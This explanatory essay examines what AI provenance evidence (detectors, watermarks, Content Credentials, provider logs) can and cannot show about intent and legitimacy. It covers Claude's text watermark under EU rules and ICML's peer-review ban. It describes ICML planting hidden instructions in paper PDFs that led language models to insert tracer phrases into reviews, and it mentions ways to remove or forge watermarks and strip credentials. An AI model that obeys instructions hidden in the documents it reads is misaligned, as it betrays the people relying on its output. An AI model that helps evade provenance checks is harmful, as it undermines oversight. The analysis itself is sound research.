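# Why provenance classifiers cannot settle questions of intent or legitimacy

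## What provenance classifiers measure, and what intent and legitimacy mean

A provenance classifier is any test that outputs whether, or how probably, an AI system helped produce something, such as an essay, a photograph, a song, a purchase or the messages of an account. Teachers, editors and content moderators use such tests, and many of them do so to find out whether somebody cheated, lied or broke a rule. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026), for instance, presents automatic detection of AI-generated content as a means for platforms to flag or demote harmful media. That infers harm from AI origin, but content can have either property without the other.

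A customer writes to a bank to say that a parcel worth £400 never arrived, gives the order number and date, and asks the bank to reverse the card payment. A chatbot has corrected the English. The sender might be someone who speaks English as a second language and is still waiting for the parcel, or someone who has received it and wants a refund anyway. Both could send exactly the same letter. A detector that picks up the chatbot's traces will return the same correct result in either case. The bank can use the courier's delivery record to tell the two senders apart.

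Many consumers and many criminals use large language models to write their messages. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites evidence from Sang and Bae that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for the same practice in 687,241 complaints to the bureau from January 2022 to August 2024. Researchers at Columbia University and their partners estimated that by April 2025 large language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data and at least 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers have not changed their strategies and mainly use AI to remove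 typos and grammatical errors, which is the same help an honest complainant wants.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a general lesson from cases like these in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". Such an email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model didn't have when it wrote the email. To make its model refuse every phishing email, a company would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is objectionable however it is used.

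### Four kinds of provenance evidence

An AI detector looks for traces of a model in the content itself, without a secret key or an attached record. Several early text detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. Machine prose tends to score low, but so does some human prose. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that people writing in a second language may keep to familiar constructions, and that technical fields encourage standard phrases.

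A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its output and that someone with the key can test for later. In text, the model usually adds it by slightly biasing its choice of words.

Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record how the file was made and edited. They follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Tampering with the record invalidates its cryptographic signature.

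The fourth source is the AI provider's own logs. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the company keeps a private log of its model's output and a detector searches that log for a match, much as plagiarism software would. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, a post by the same group on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that only the providers hold the prompts, so only they can report how much of an item a human contributed.

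Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent assessment of how reliable this evidence is, though it covers images, audio and video and largely leaves out text. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors could reach about 95% accuracy or better on media from known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool the detector. Off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse. In research they cite, precision fell below 70% on difficult benchmarks, which means that more than three in ten of the flagged images were not AI-made. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases fewer than 30%. The report also describes a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it still misses do more damage than they would if nobody believed the detector.

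The other methods have different weaknesses. Watermark detection is probabilistic, and a skilled attacker can remove a watermark or, after working out the algorithm, forge one. Paraphrasing also weakens text watermarks, and short passages make them harder to detect. Taking a screenshot of a picture strips its Content Credentials, and some social media sites discard them on upload. An attacker can then attach a new record containing false claims. The Microsoft paper does not cover text logs, but it does assess fingerprinting, the nearest equivalent for media, in which a company stores a compact code for each file and uses it to look up later copies. Two different pictures can share a code, so a person has to check the matches. Logs and fingerprint databases also lack the output of models that people run privately on their own machines.

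Combining methods helps. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of credential, watermark and fingerprint results, and 20 gave high confidence. All 20 depended on a valid C2PA record that matched the file exactly. High confidence here means that the file is the one somebody signed and that nobody has altered the signer's claims since. They write that "Validated provenance does not prove content is true".

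One of its attack scenarios requires no false record. Someone takes a genuine photograph, uses an AI tool to retouch a trivial part of it, and obtains a truthful credential stating that AI modified part of the image. Viewers who see only a short "AI-modified" label may then dismiss the whole photograph as fake. The paper proposes displaying the original and marking the edited area so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

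### Provenance, intent, legitimacy and harm

People tend to conflate four questions in such cases: whether AI was involved, what the person intended, whether the use was permissible, and whether anyone was harmed. Provenance evidence bears directly on only the first.

Intent is what the responsible person aimed at or knowingly accepted when acting. Criminal law grades states of mind more finely than everyday speech does. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has four grades:

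- Purpose: the result is the person's conscious object.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk.

The same bank letter, word for word, can come from a sender with any of these states of mind, or none. A sender who has the parcel at home and wants the money acts with purpose. A sender who has a chatbot write the whole claim and signs it unread, knowing that chatbots make up details, is reckless about whether it is true. If the sender never thought of that risk, they could be accused of negligence at most.

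A use is legitimate if the law, rule, contract or consent that governs the situation permits it. If the bank has no rule about chatbots, the legal problem is the lie, not the tool used to write it. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. Provenance evidence is far more useful when a rule covers the tool itself. If an essay competition bars chatbots, using one breaks the rule whatever the entrant hoped to achieve. The Model Penal Code likewise leaves room for offences of absolute liability, to which its state-of-mind requirements do not apply.

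Bad intent and harm, meaning damage to someone's interests, can each occur without the other. According to the official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006*, the gain or loss "does not actually have to take place", so the lying sender commits the offence even if the bank refuses to pay. But if a neighbour took in the parcel and forgot to mention it, the customer tells the bank something untrue in good faith, and someone loses £400. This is not fraud, because a representation is false under the Act only if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading.

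In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same independence in real cases. They reviewed every use of AI that WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to read typed messages to voters. For the 39 deceptive items, they estimated that photo editing or a voice actor would have cost a forger without AI no more than a few hundred dollars each time. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. The collection is small and may well have gaps, so the even split is weak evidence about political AI in general. The questions they used to sort the cases are more instructive: what each item led its audience to believe, and whether its maker had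 been open about it.

People can also lie about authentic material. *TRIED*, a framework from the human rights organisation WITNESS for judging detection tools (anlen and Wojciak), describes a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate who dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Forensic experts concluded that the video was authentic but had trouble demonstrating it, because it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a recording than to find a manipulation.

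Schnell describes how a detector's score becomes an accusation. An analyst finds a statistical resemblance between a text and machine prose, attributes the text to a class of source, claims that a particular person did something, and finally claims that the person broke a rule. Each step needs additional evidence. A student may have written an essay and still used prohibited help, while another may have used a grammar tool that the course allows. Even an honest admission of AI use leaves many of these questions unanswered. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls the statement that AI was used in a manuscript "often true but weak" because it does not distinguish a model that checked the grammar from one that shaped the argument. He proposes that authors record intent and human control separately from what the machine generated.

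### The accuracy ceiling

The accuracy of any test of an artefact has a mathematical limit. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between a pile of letters from honest senders and a pile from dishonest senders, then draws a letter from the chosen pile. The best possible test for identifying the pile uses the exact frequency of each letter in both piles and picks the one where the drawn letter is more common. It is wrong only when the letter came from the other pile, which happens more often the more the piles overlap.

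The total variation distance, TV, measures the opposite of overlap. It is 0 when both piles contain the same letters in the same proportions, and 1 when no letter occurs in both. To calculate it, take the difference between the two proportions for every possible letter, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. With equal priors, that is, when both piles are equally likely at the outset,

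best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a test can improve on that by at most half the separation (TV) between the piles. Schnell derives this rule for human and AI text, in the equivalent form that the smallest possible error is (1 − TV)/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives it as a well-known lemma about any two distributions, so it also applies to honest and dishonest letters.

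Suppose 30% of honest letters are clumsy, 40% plain and 30% polished, while the shares among dishonest letters are 10%, 40% and 50%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, which gives a TV of 0.2. The best test based on style alone is then right 60% of the time. If dishonest senders change their style until the shares match, TV falls to zero and accuracy to 50%. More training data or a larger model would not help, because the style of a letter would no longer contain any information about the sender's honesty.

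Collecting more letters helps only if the TV between the two sources is above zero. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that when two sources differ even slightly, the TV between whole collections of their texts approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews a result that the number of independent samples needed for a reliable test grows with 1/TV², so a TV one-tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many texts.

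Exact equality is an idealisation, since real scams often contain a suspicious link or an odd request. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses as the best defence against phishing. But fluent machine prose seems to be removing some of the old clues. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails the researchers generated with commercial models were closer in vocabulary to legitimate email than older phishing was. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two language models as filters and found them good at spotting phishing, though their performance depended on whether they also received metadata, the information sent with a message's text. They had difficulty telling spam from valid email, a distinction the study calls subjective.

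### A perfect detector and a rare harm

The ceiling assumes that honest and dishonest items are equally common. In most settings harm is much rarer, so the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, matters a great deal. Schnell illustrates the problem for AI detection with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human essays. If half of the essays come from AI, 95% of those it flags will be AI-made, but if only 1% do, the figure drops to 16%.

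Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts with a detector of AI involvement that never errs. In this hypothetical case, 1% of the posts are harmful, 30% of all posts are AI-made, and 60% of the harmful posts are AI-made.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made (flagged) | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |
| Not AI-made (not flagged) | 40 | 6,960 | 7,000 |
| All posts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

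Of the 3,000 flagged posts, 60 (2%) are harmful. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 49 harmless posts for each harmful one and would still miss the 40% of harmful posts that people wrote without AI.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the flag as evidence. It is the rate of flags among harmful posts divided by the rate among harmless ones, which is 60% over 29.7%, or about 2. Before the test, the odds that a post was harmful were 1 to 99. The flag roughly doubles them, to 1 to 49. A flagged post is therefore still far more likely to be harmless, and a moderator would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach even odds. The flag's TV is the gap between 60% and 29.7%, about 0.30, so even on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, the flag alone could sort at most about 65% of them correctly.

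The detector is still useful for deciding what to read first, because a flagged post is twice as likely to be harmful as a random one. Moderators with time to read 3,000 posts would find 60 harmful ones if they read flagged posts, and about 30 if they picked posts at random.

Improving the detector hardly changes these numbers. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-made and other posts, and whose mistakes are unrelated to harm, flags 3,200 posts, of which 59 (1.8%) are harmful. With a perfect detector, the share is 2%. The habits of the people posting matter more. If every harmful post were AI-made, 3.3% of the posts flagged by a perfect detector would be harmful. If honest users took up AI until it had a part in 60% of all posts, while the habits of harmful users stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would drop to exactly 1, and a flag from a perfect detector would no longer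 change the probability that a post is harmful.

An AI flag can even count in the sender's favour. The Columbia researchers found that at least 14% of business email compromise messages were written with AI. If the true share is 14%, and a company's staff use AI for 20% of their ordinary email, then a flag on an email at that company makes it slightly less likely to be an attack.

Knott and colleagues want reliable detectors for reasons that this arithmetic does not undermine. They grant that people and machines can both produce harmful or misleading content, but they worry that AI lets people deliver work they did not produce and perhaps do not understand, and lets one person publish vastly more than before. A school that certifies a student's own ability needs to know whether the student produced the work. An investigator can also observe mass publishing in an account's volume and timing,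 without settling who or what wrote each message. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about AI companies: an analyst reviewing an account after the fact may have hundreds of its queries to examine, and sometimes the finished attack as evidence of intent, whereas a model judging a single request has only that request.

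## Claude's text watermark and the European Union's marking rules

On 2 August 2026, the European Union began requiring AI companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, complied by putting a watermark in Claude's text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark applies worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

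Such a mark is stronger evidence of AI use than a judgement about style. A column in GeekWire calls it "a statistical test with a computable error rate", whereas earlier accusations relied on a hunch or on software that guesses from tone and rhythm. But the test only measures whether Claude is likely to have chosen the words. The watermark does not record the facts on which the EU's rules depend: what the AI did to the text, whether a person reviewed the result and who takes responsibility for publishing it.

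### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" might continue with "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". Readers seldom care whether they get "overcast" or "grey".

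The watermark replaces the random number with one that a key holder can reconstruct. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It works like this for each word:

1. The software combines a secret key with the few words that come just before. The result is a seed, a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever someone repeats the calculation.
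2. From the seed, the software computes a secret score for each candidate word, valid only at this point in the text.
3. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament, in which the higher score wins each pairing. Practical Ecommerce illustrates this with eight places shared among durian, mango, lychee and papaya. The model fills the places by drawing from its own probabilities, so a likely word can hold several. After three rounds, mango is left.
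4. The model writes the winner and moves on. The preceding words are now different, and so are the seed and the scores, which is why mango may lose in the next sentence.

Some press accounts describe a different design. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, writes that a watermark splits the candidate words into two groups and nudges the model towards one of them. Anthropic explained a day later that its method changes only the source of the randomness, so Claude does not generally come to prefer "overcast" over "grey". Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

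The key holder can test a text without the model or the prompt. The detector recomputes each word's secret score from the key and the preceding words, then checks whether high scores appear more often than expected by chance. High and low scores are equally common in text written without the key, but high scores are more common in Claude's text because words with high scores won the tournaments.

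A simplified version with a single round shows how much each word contributes. Suppose every score is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the model draws two candidates. If they are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which gives a probability of 3/4. If the model happens to draw the same word twice, there is no contest, and the word scores 1 half of the time. Where *c* is the probability of drawing the same word twice,

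probability that the chosen word scores 1 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, *c* is 1/2 and the probability is 62.5%, compared with 50% in unmarked text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so *c* is 1, the probability is 50%, and the word contributes no evidence. The same is true of the answer to a sum and of most computer code, which may stop working if one term changes. Comments inside the code can be worded more freely, so they can carry the mark.

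One word with a 62.5% chance of a high score is very weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many words. The table assumes that every word in the text was a choice between two equally likely words.

| Number of choices | High scores expected with the watermark | High scores expected without it | Chance that unmarked text reaches the watermarked level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 8 | 23% |
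| 160 | 100 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 250 | 200 | about 1 in 3 million |

The expected surplus of high scores grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. This is why a sentence is too short to test and an essay may be long enough. These figures do not describe Claude's detector, because real text mixes free choices with forced ones and the real method runs more rounds.

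Editing weakens the signal gradually. Replacing a word removes its score and changes the seeds for the next few words, but the rest of the text keeps its pattern. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but disappear if someone replaces every word.

### What a detected mark proves, and who can look for one

According to Anthropic, a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. It cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It contains no information about the user, their organisation or their chats, and it does not settle who owns the text or is legally responsible for it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that people may have changed marked text or combined it with other material after Claude processed it.

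A missing mark proves even less than a detected one. Even a long, unedited passage without the mark may come from a Claude model that did not yet have the watermark, or from another company's model, which would use a different key and perhaps a different method.

In early December 2026, the help page listed 19 Claude models that carry the text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

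Most people cannot test a text for the watermark themselves because the detector is in private preview. It is open to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. A bank that wants to test its customers' letters would not qualify under either category. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it only reads the Content Credentials attached to files and does not test text.

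This restricted access fits poorly with the law's purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that marking without a means of detection is not enough, and that the means must be available to people who may encounter the content. The guidelines are not binding, and Anthropic says its access policy is consistent with the industry code it has signed. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson had told EUobserver he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

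### Does a proofread email carry the mark?

The headline of Stan's article in The Next Web said that readers' proofread email would get a label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) made the more careful claim that text may trigger a detection even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic's help page supports that wording, since it still lists proofreading among the uses after which the output "can carry a Claude mark".

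In its longer explanation, however, Anthropic says that if a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words it returns are the user's own. The watermark can therefore exist only in a handful of corrections, which "might be too few to register". The GeekWire column agrees and says people online got this case wrong.

The two accounts are compatible because marking text is different from being able to detect the mark. Claude runs the watermarking procedure on everything it writes, including a corrected email, but a copied word carries no signal because Claude has no alternative to choose from. Suppose Claude returns a 600-word email with eight corrections, each an even choice between two words. In the simplified scheme, the watermark adds one high score to the 300 expected by chance, but chance alone typically moves that total by about 12 in either direction,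 so no detector could find the mark.

Stan's headline is closer to the truth when proofreading turns into rewriting. A user who asks Claude to make the same email sound more professional may get every sentence rewritten, with hundreds of new word choices. Many people would describe both requests as having Claude check an email. The detector would probably find a clear mark in the rewritten version and none in the proofread one, though the sender's facts, purpose and responsibility for the message are the same.

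### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer, such as a newspaper whose staff write with Claude, uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

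Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated or manipulated content in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable. The United Nations University quotes the requirement that the marking be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers need not mark output when their system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter the user's input, or is authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime.

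In the European Commission's examples, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation need no mark. Neither do transcripts of conversations or speech aids that turn a disabled person's own input into words. Summaries do need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The marking duty does not cover source code.

Claude's watermark therefore also marks text that the Act exempts, most obviously translations. Stan attributes this to the design, because a model-level watermark cannot distinguish between tasks. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, defends Anthropic's choice, arguing that exempting providers from marking edited text does not forbid them to mark it. That seems to be the right reading of the law, and it means that nobody can infer from a detected mark that the Act required one.

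Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly disclose deep fakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video, and to label AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Private correspondence does not count as published. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns companies that Anthropic's invisible watermark fulfills Anthropic's duty but not their own duties as deployers.

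A deployer does not have to label such text if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. The exemption lapses if someone has an AI system rewrite part of the text after the editor has signed it off.

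These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but a later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. That transition has now ended. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts and assessed as adequate by the European Commission and the EU's AI Board. The code calls for providers to use several layers of marking, so Claude attaches Content Credentials to files and also puts a watermark in text. About 190 organisations have signed the code, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

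### Three texts, tested and judged

A customer in Dublin writes a 400-word letter in Portuguese to tell a bank that a parcel never arrived, and has Claude translate it into English. Claude chose every English word, so a detector would probably find the watermark. The Commission exempts translations from marking, and the customer has no duty to label a private letter. An honest and a dishonest claimant would get the same detector result, so the bank still needs the courier's delivery record to check the claim.

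Suppose a local newspaper has Claude write an 800-word article on the town council's budget. An editor checks the figures against the council's papers, corrects two of them and approves the article, and the publisher's name and contact details appear on the website. The detector would report a strong mark, but the newspaper would not have to label the article. If the editor had only glanced at the spelling, the newspaper would have to label it. The detector's result would be almost the same in both cases, because correcting two figures hardly affects the score. A regulator checking whether the newspaper had complied would have to ask for the editor's notes or the record of approval.

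For the third text, a fraudster downloads an open model, runs it on a private computer, and uses it to write a message warning that the recipient's bank account is at risk and the money must be moved to a "safe" account today. Whoever runs an open model controls the software that picks the words, and can leave out a watermark even if the developer supplied one. Claude's detector finds nothing because Claude had no part in the message. The labelling rule for public-interest text does not cover a message to one victim. Fraud law covers it, and the evidence is the false claim and who controls the "safe" account.

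A recipient who is reassured by a missing mark would be worse off than one who had never heard of watermarks. If fraudsters move to unmarked models while honest customers keep using commercial ones, a detected mark will become weak evidence of honesty.

The European Commission says that when a hosting service receives a notice about illegal content, the mark or label "should not influence the assessment and the decision on the illegality". The service should apply only the law that governs the content, such as criminal, trademark or copyright law. The Commission also writes that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, so marking systems should not process information about the creator.

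### The case for marking and Masnick's objection

The Commission wants marking to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. Readers who know a machine produced a text can consider that when deciding how much to rely on it. Large online platforms can use the marks to find and label AI content, to help meet their duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

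For fact-checkers, a watermark can sometimes come close to settling the matter. Suppose someone tries to sell a newspaper the typed text of a diary, claiming it was written in English in 2015 and never edited since. A strong Claude watermark throughout several thousand words would be very hard to reconcile with that story, because Claude did not exist in 2015. The watermark is strong evidence here because the seller has made a specific claim about how the text was written.

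Watermarks are also fairer than style detectors to people whose prose is plain or formulaic. Their word choices are unrelated to Anthropic's key, so their risk of being falsely flagged depends on the threshold the detector's operator sets and hardly on how they write.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks watermarking will hurt honest users. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Masnick notes that some people have AI write for them while others, Masnick included, use it to review and edit their own work. A watermark "reduces all of that to a simple binary" of whether the text involved AI at all. Masnick argues that deepfakes, the threat lawmakers had in mind, have so far caused little trouble, while many people are hostile to any use of AI and now have a detector they can use to accuse others. Techdirt's *How AI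 Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) raises the same concern about non-native English speakers and some disabled people, whose legitimate uses get the same label as the bad ones.

The Commission's guidelines support Masnick's point that the result is binary. Under them, a result should be readable by people and indicate whether content "has been AI-generated or manipulated", but it need not indicate how much of it was. Someone with the watermark key could try to estimate that amount from the scores, but this would be difficult. In the simplified scheme, a text with 160 free choices, all made by Claude, gives as strong a detection as a text with 640, of which Claude made half. The proportion of high scores would distinguish the two, at 62.5% and about 56%. But a text that Claude wrote alone could also have 56% high scores if its subject left fewer words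 open to choice.

The accusations Masnick fears would also fall more often on people who write in another language and have Claude translate the result than on native speakers who have it correct a few commas. The translation will carry a strong watermark, while the corrected text will usually carry no detectable one. The Commission exempts both uses from marking because it regards neither as changing the substance of the text.

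Anthropic still restricts access to its text detector, so it is not yet available to everyone, as Masnick describes. The restriction is less reassuring for students, because educational organisations are among those that can apply for access, and a school or university can punish a student based on a result. Anthropic also plans to widen access over time.

The follow-up article describes a separate danger identified by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She has used no AI, but her production software supports Content Credentials and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so her files might reveal who she is. Claude's text watermark carries no such information, so this objection applies to badly designed file metadata rather than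 to the watermark.

Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) makes a different criticism of the Code of Practice. It finds the code's answers to several open questions sensible, but argues that deepfakes and disinformation, scams, and content moderation are separate problems that a single demand for detectability cannot address equally well. The worked examples above support that view, since the kind of mark that could expose a forged diary would be useless against a scammer with an open model.

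Masnick points writers who want to explain how they used AI to the REAL Rating, a one-to-five scale of how much a piece of work relied on it. A writer could use the rating to tell readers that Claude reviewed a draft but did not write it, which a watermark cannot show. Readers would have to take the writer's word for it, and a dishonest writer could choose a lower number.

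## Universities and conferences that restrict AI use

Evidence that someone used AI is most useful where a rule forbids AI use itself. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) barred some of its peer reviewers from using AI for 2026, and in March it rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken that rule. Universities have punished students over high scores from AI detectors, which look like similar evidence, but a New York court and the student ombudsman for England and Wales have found serious faults in several of those decisions.

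### ICML's ban on language models in peer review

ICML assigned each peer reviewer one of two policies on using large language models. Policy A prohibited the models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish the review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to outline or write the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the organisers, reports that everyone under Policy A had chosen it or said that either policy would do.

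To find violations, the organisers hid text in the PDF of every submitted paper, instructing language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. A person reading the paper would not see the text, but a model given the file would process it. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

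The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked every flagged review to rule out cases where the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instructions. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review in return for having their own work considered. Regardless of merit, ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions.

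Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews written under Policy A at 0.0001. Because the phrases were random, a reviewer's command of English should make little difference to that risk. The test also does not flag permitted uses such as grammar checking, because a checker that sees only the reviewer's own text cannot insert phrases hidden in the paper. Some reviewers have since written to the organisers to accept responsibility. Many others probably escaped detection, since the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and is easy to get round. The organisers think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave a model the PDF and copied out the answer.

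The phrases nearly settle the matter because these reviewers had knowingly accepted a ban on the tool itself, and because the test almost never flags an innocent person. The same phrases would prove little under Policy B, because a reviewer could have asked a model about the paper's mathematics and then had it polish a review written by hand, both of which that policy permits. If ICML had put the ban in a handbook that nobody had to acknowledge, some of the 506 could have said they had never seen it. If the test had wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews across the whole conference, it would have produced about as many false accusations as true ones.

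Even so, the organisers say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who studied a paper for a day and then had a model write up the notes broke Policy A, as did one who had a model write the review without opening the paper.

The computer scientist Ben Recht ridicules the "sting operation" in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He points out that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered a survey behind the two policies, predicts that next year's reviewers will look for hidden instructions first, and considers reviewing on this scale already meaningless. These objections to the rule and the conference give little reason to doubt that the 506 broke the rule.

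NeurIPS, another large AI conference, later hid instructions in the papers under review, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that "designing a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" on which reviewing depends. Auer had at first rejected a paper because the hidden text looked like an attempt by its authors to manipulate the reviews. The phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which a reviewer might easily write unaided, so ICML's tiny error rate does not apply to the NeurIPS version. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told the magazine that researchers there had expressed "overwhelming support".

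### How often detectors flag human writing

Two studies from 2023, summarised in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), still hurt the reputation of the style-based detectors that universities use, such as Turnitin. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools and found that none reached 80% accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native writers as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by native writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links the second result to predictable wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

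The best commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives on text written without AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text, and the detector flagged two (0.01%). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts, though a sample that small cannot rule out a true rate of 1%.

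Some AI detectors may also no longer falsely flag non-native writers more often than native ones. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test.

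Publicly available research detectors give very different results on the same writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. After professional editors corrected the manuscripts by hand, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. A university that quotes a false-positive rate therefore has to name the detector and the kind of writing it was tested on. None of these recent studies tested Turnitin, which features in most of the student disputes described below.

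### A cohort of 10,000 essays

The low rates apply to text with no AI in it. EdCentral's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* reports a 2026 survey in which 94% of students said they use generative AI to support assessed work. Polishing leaves traces in the wording, but other help, such as having a difficult idea explained, may not.

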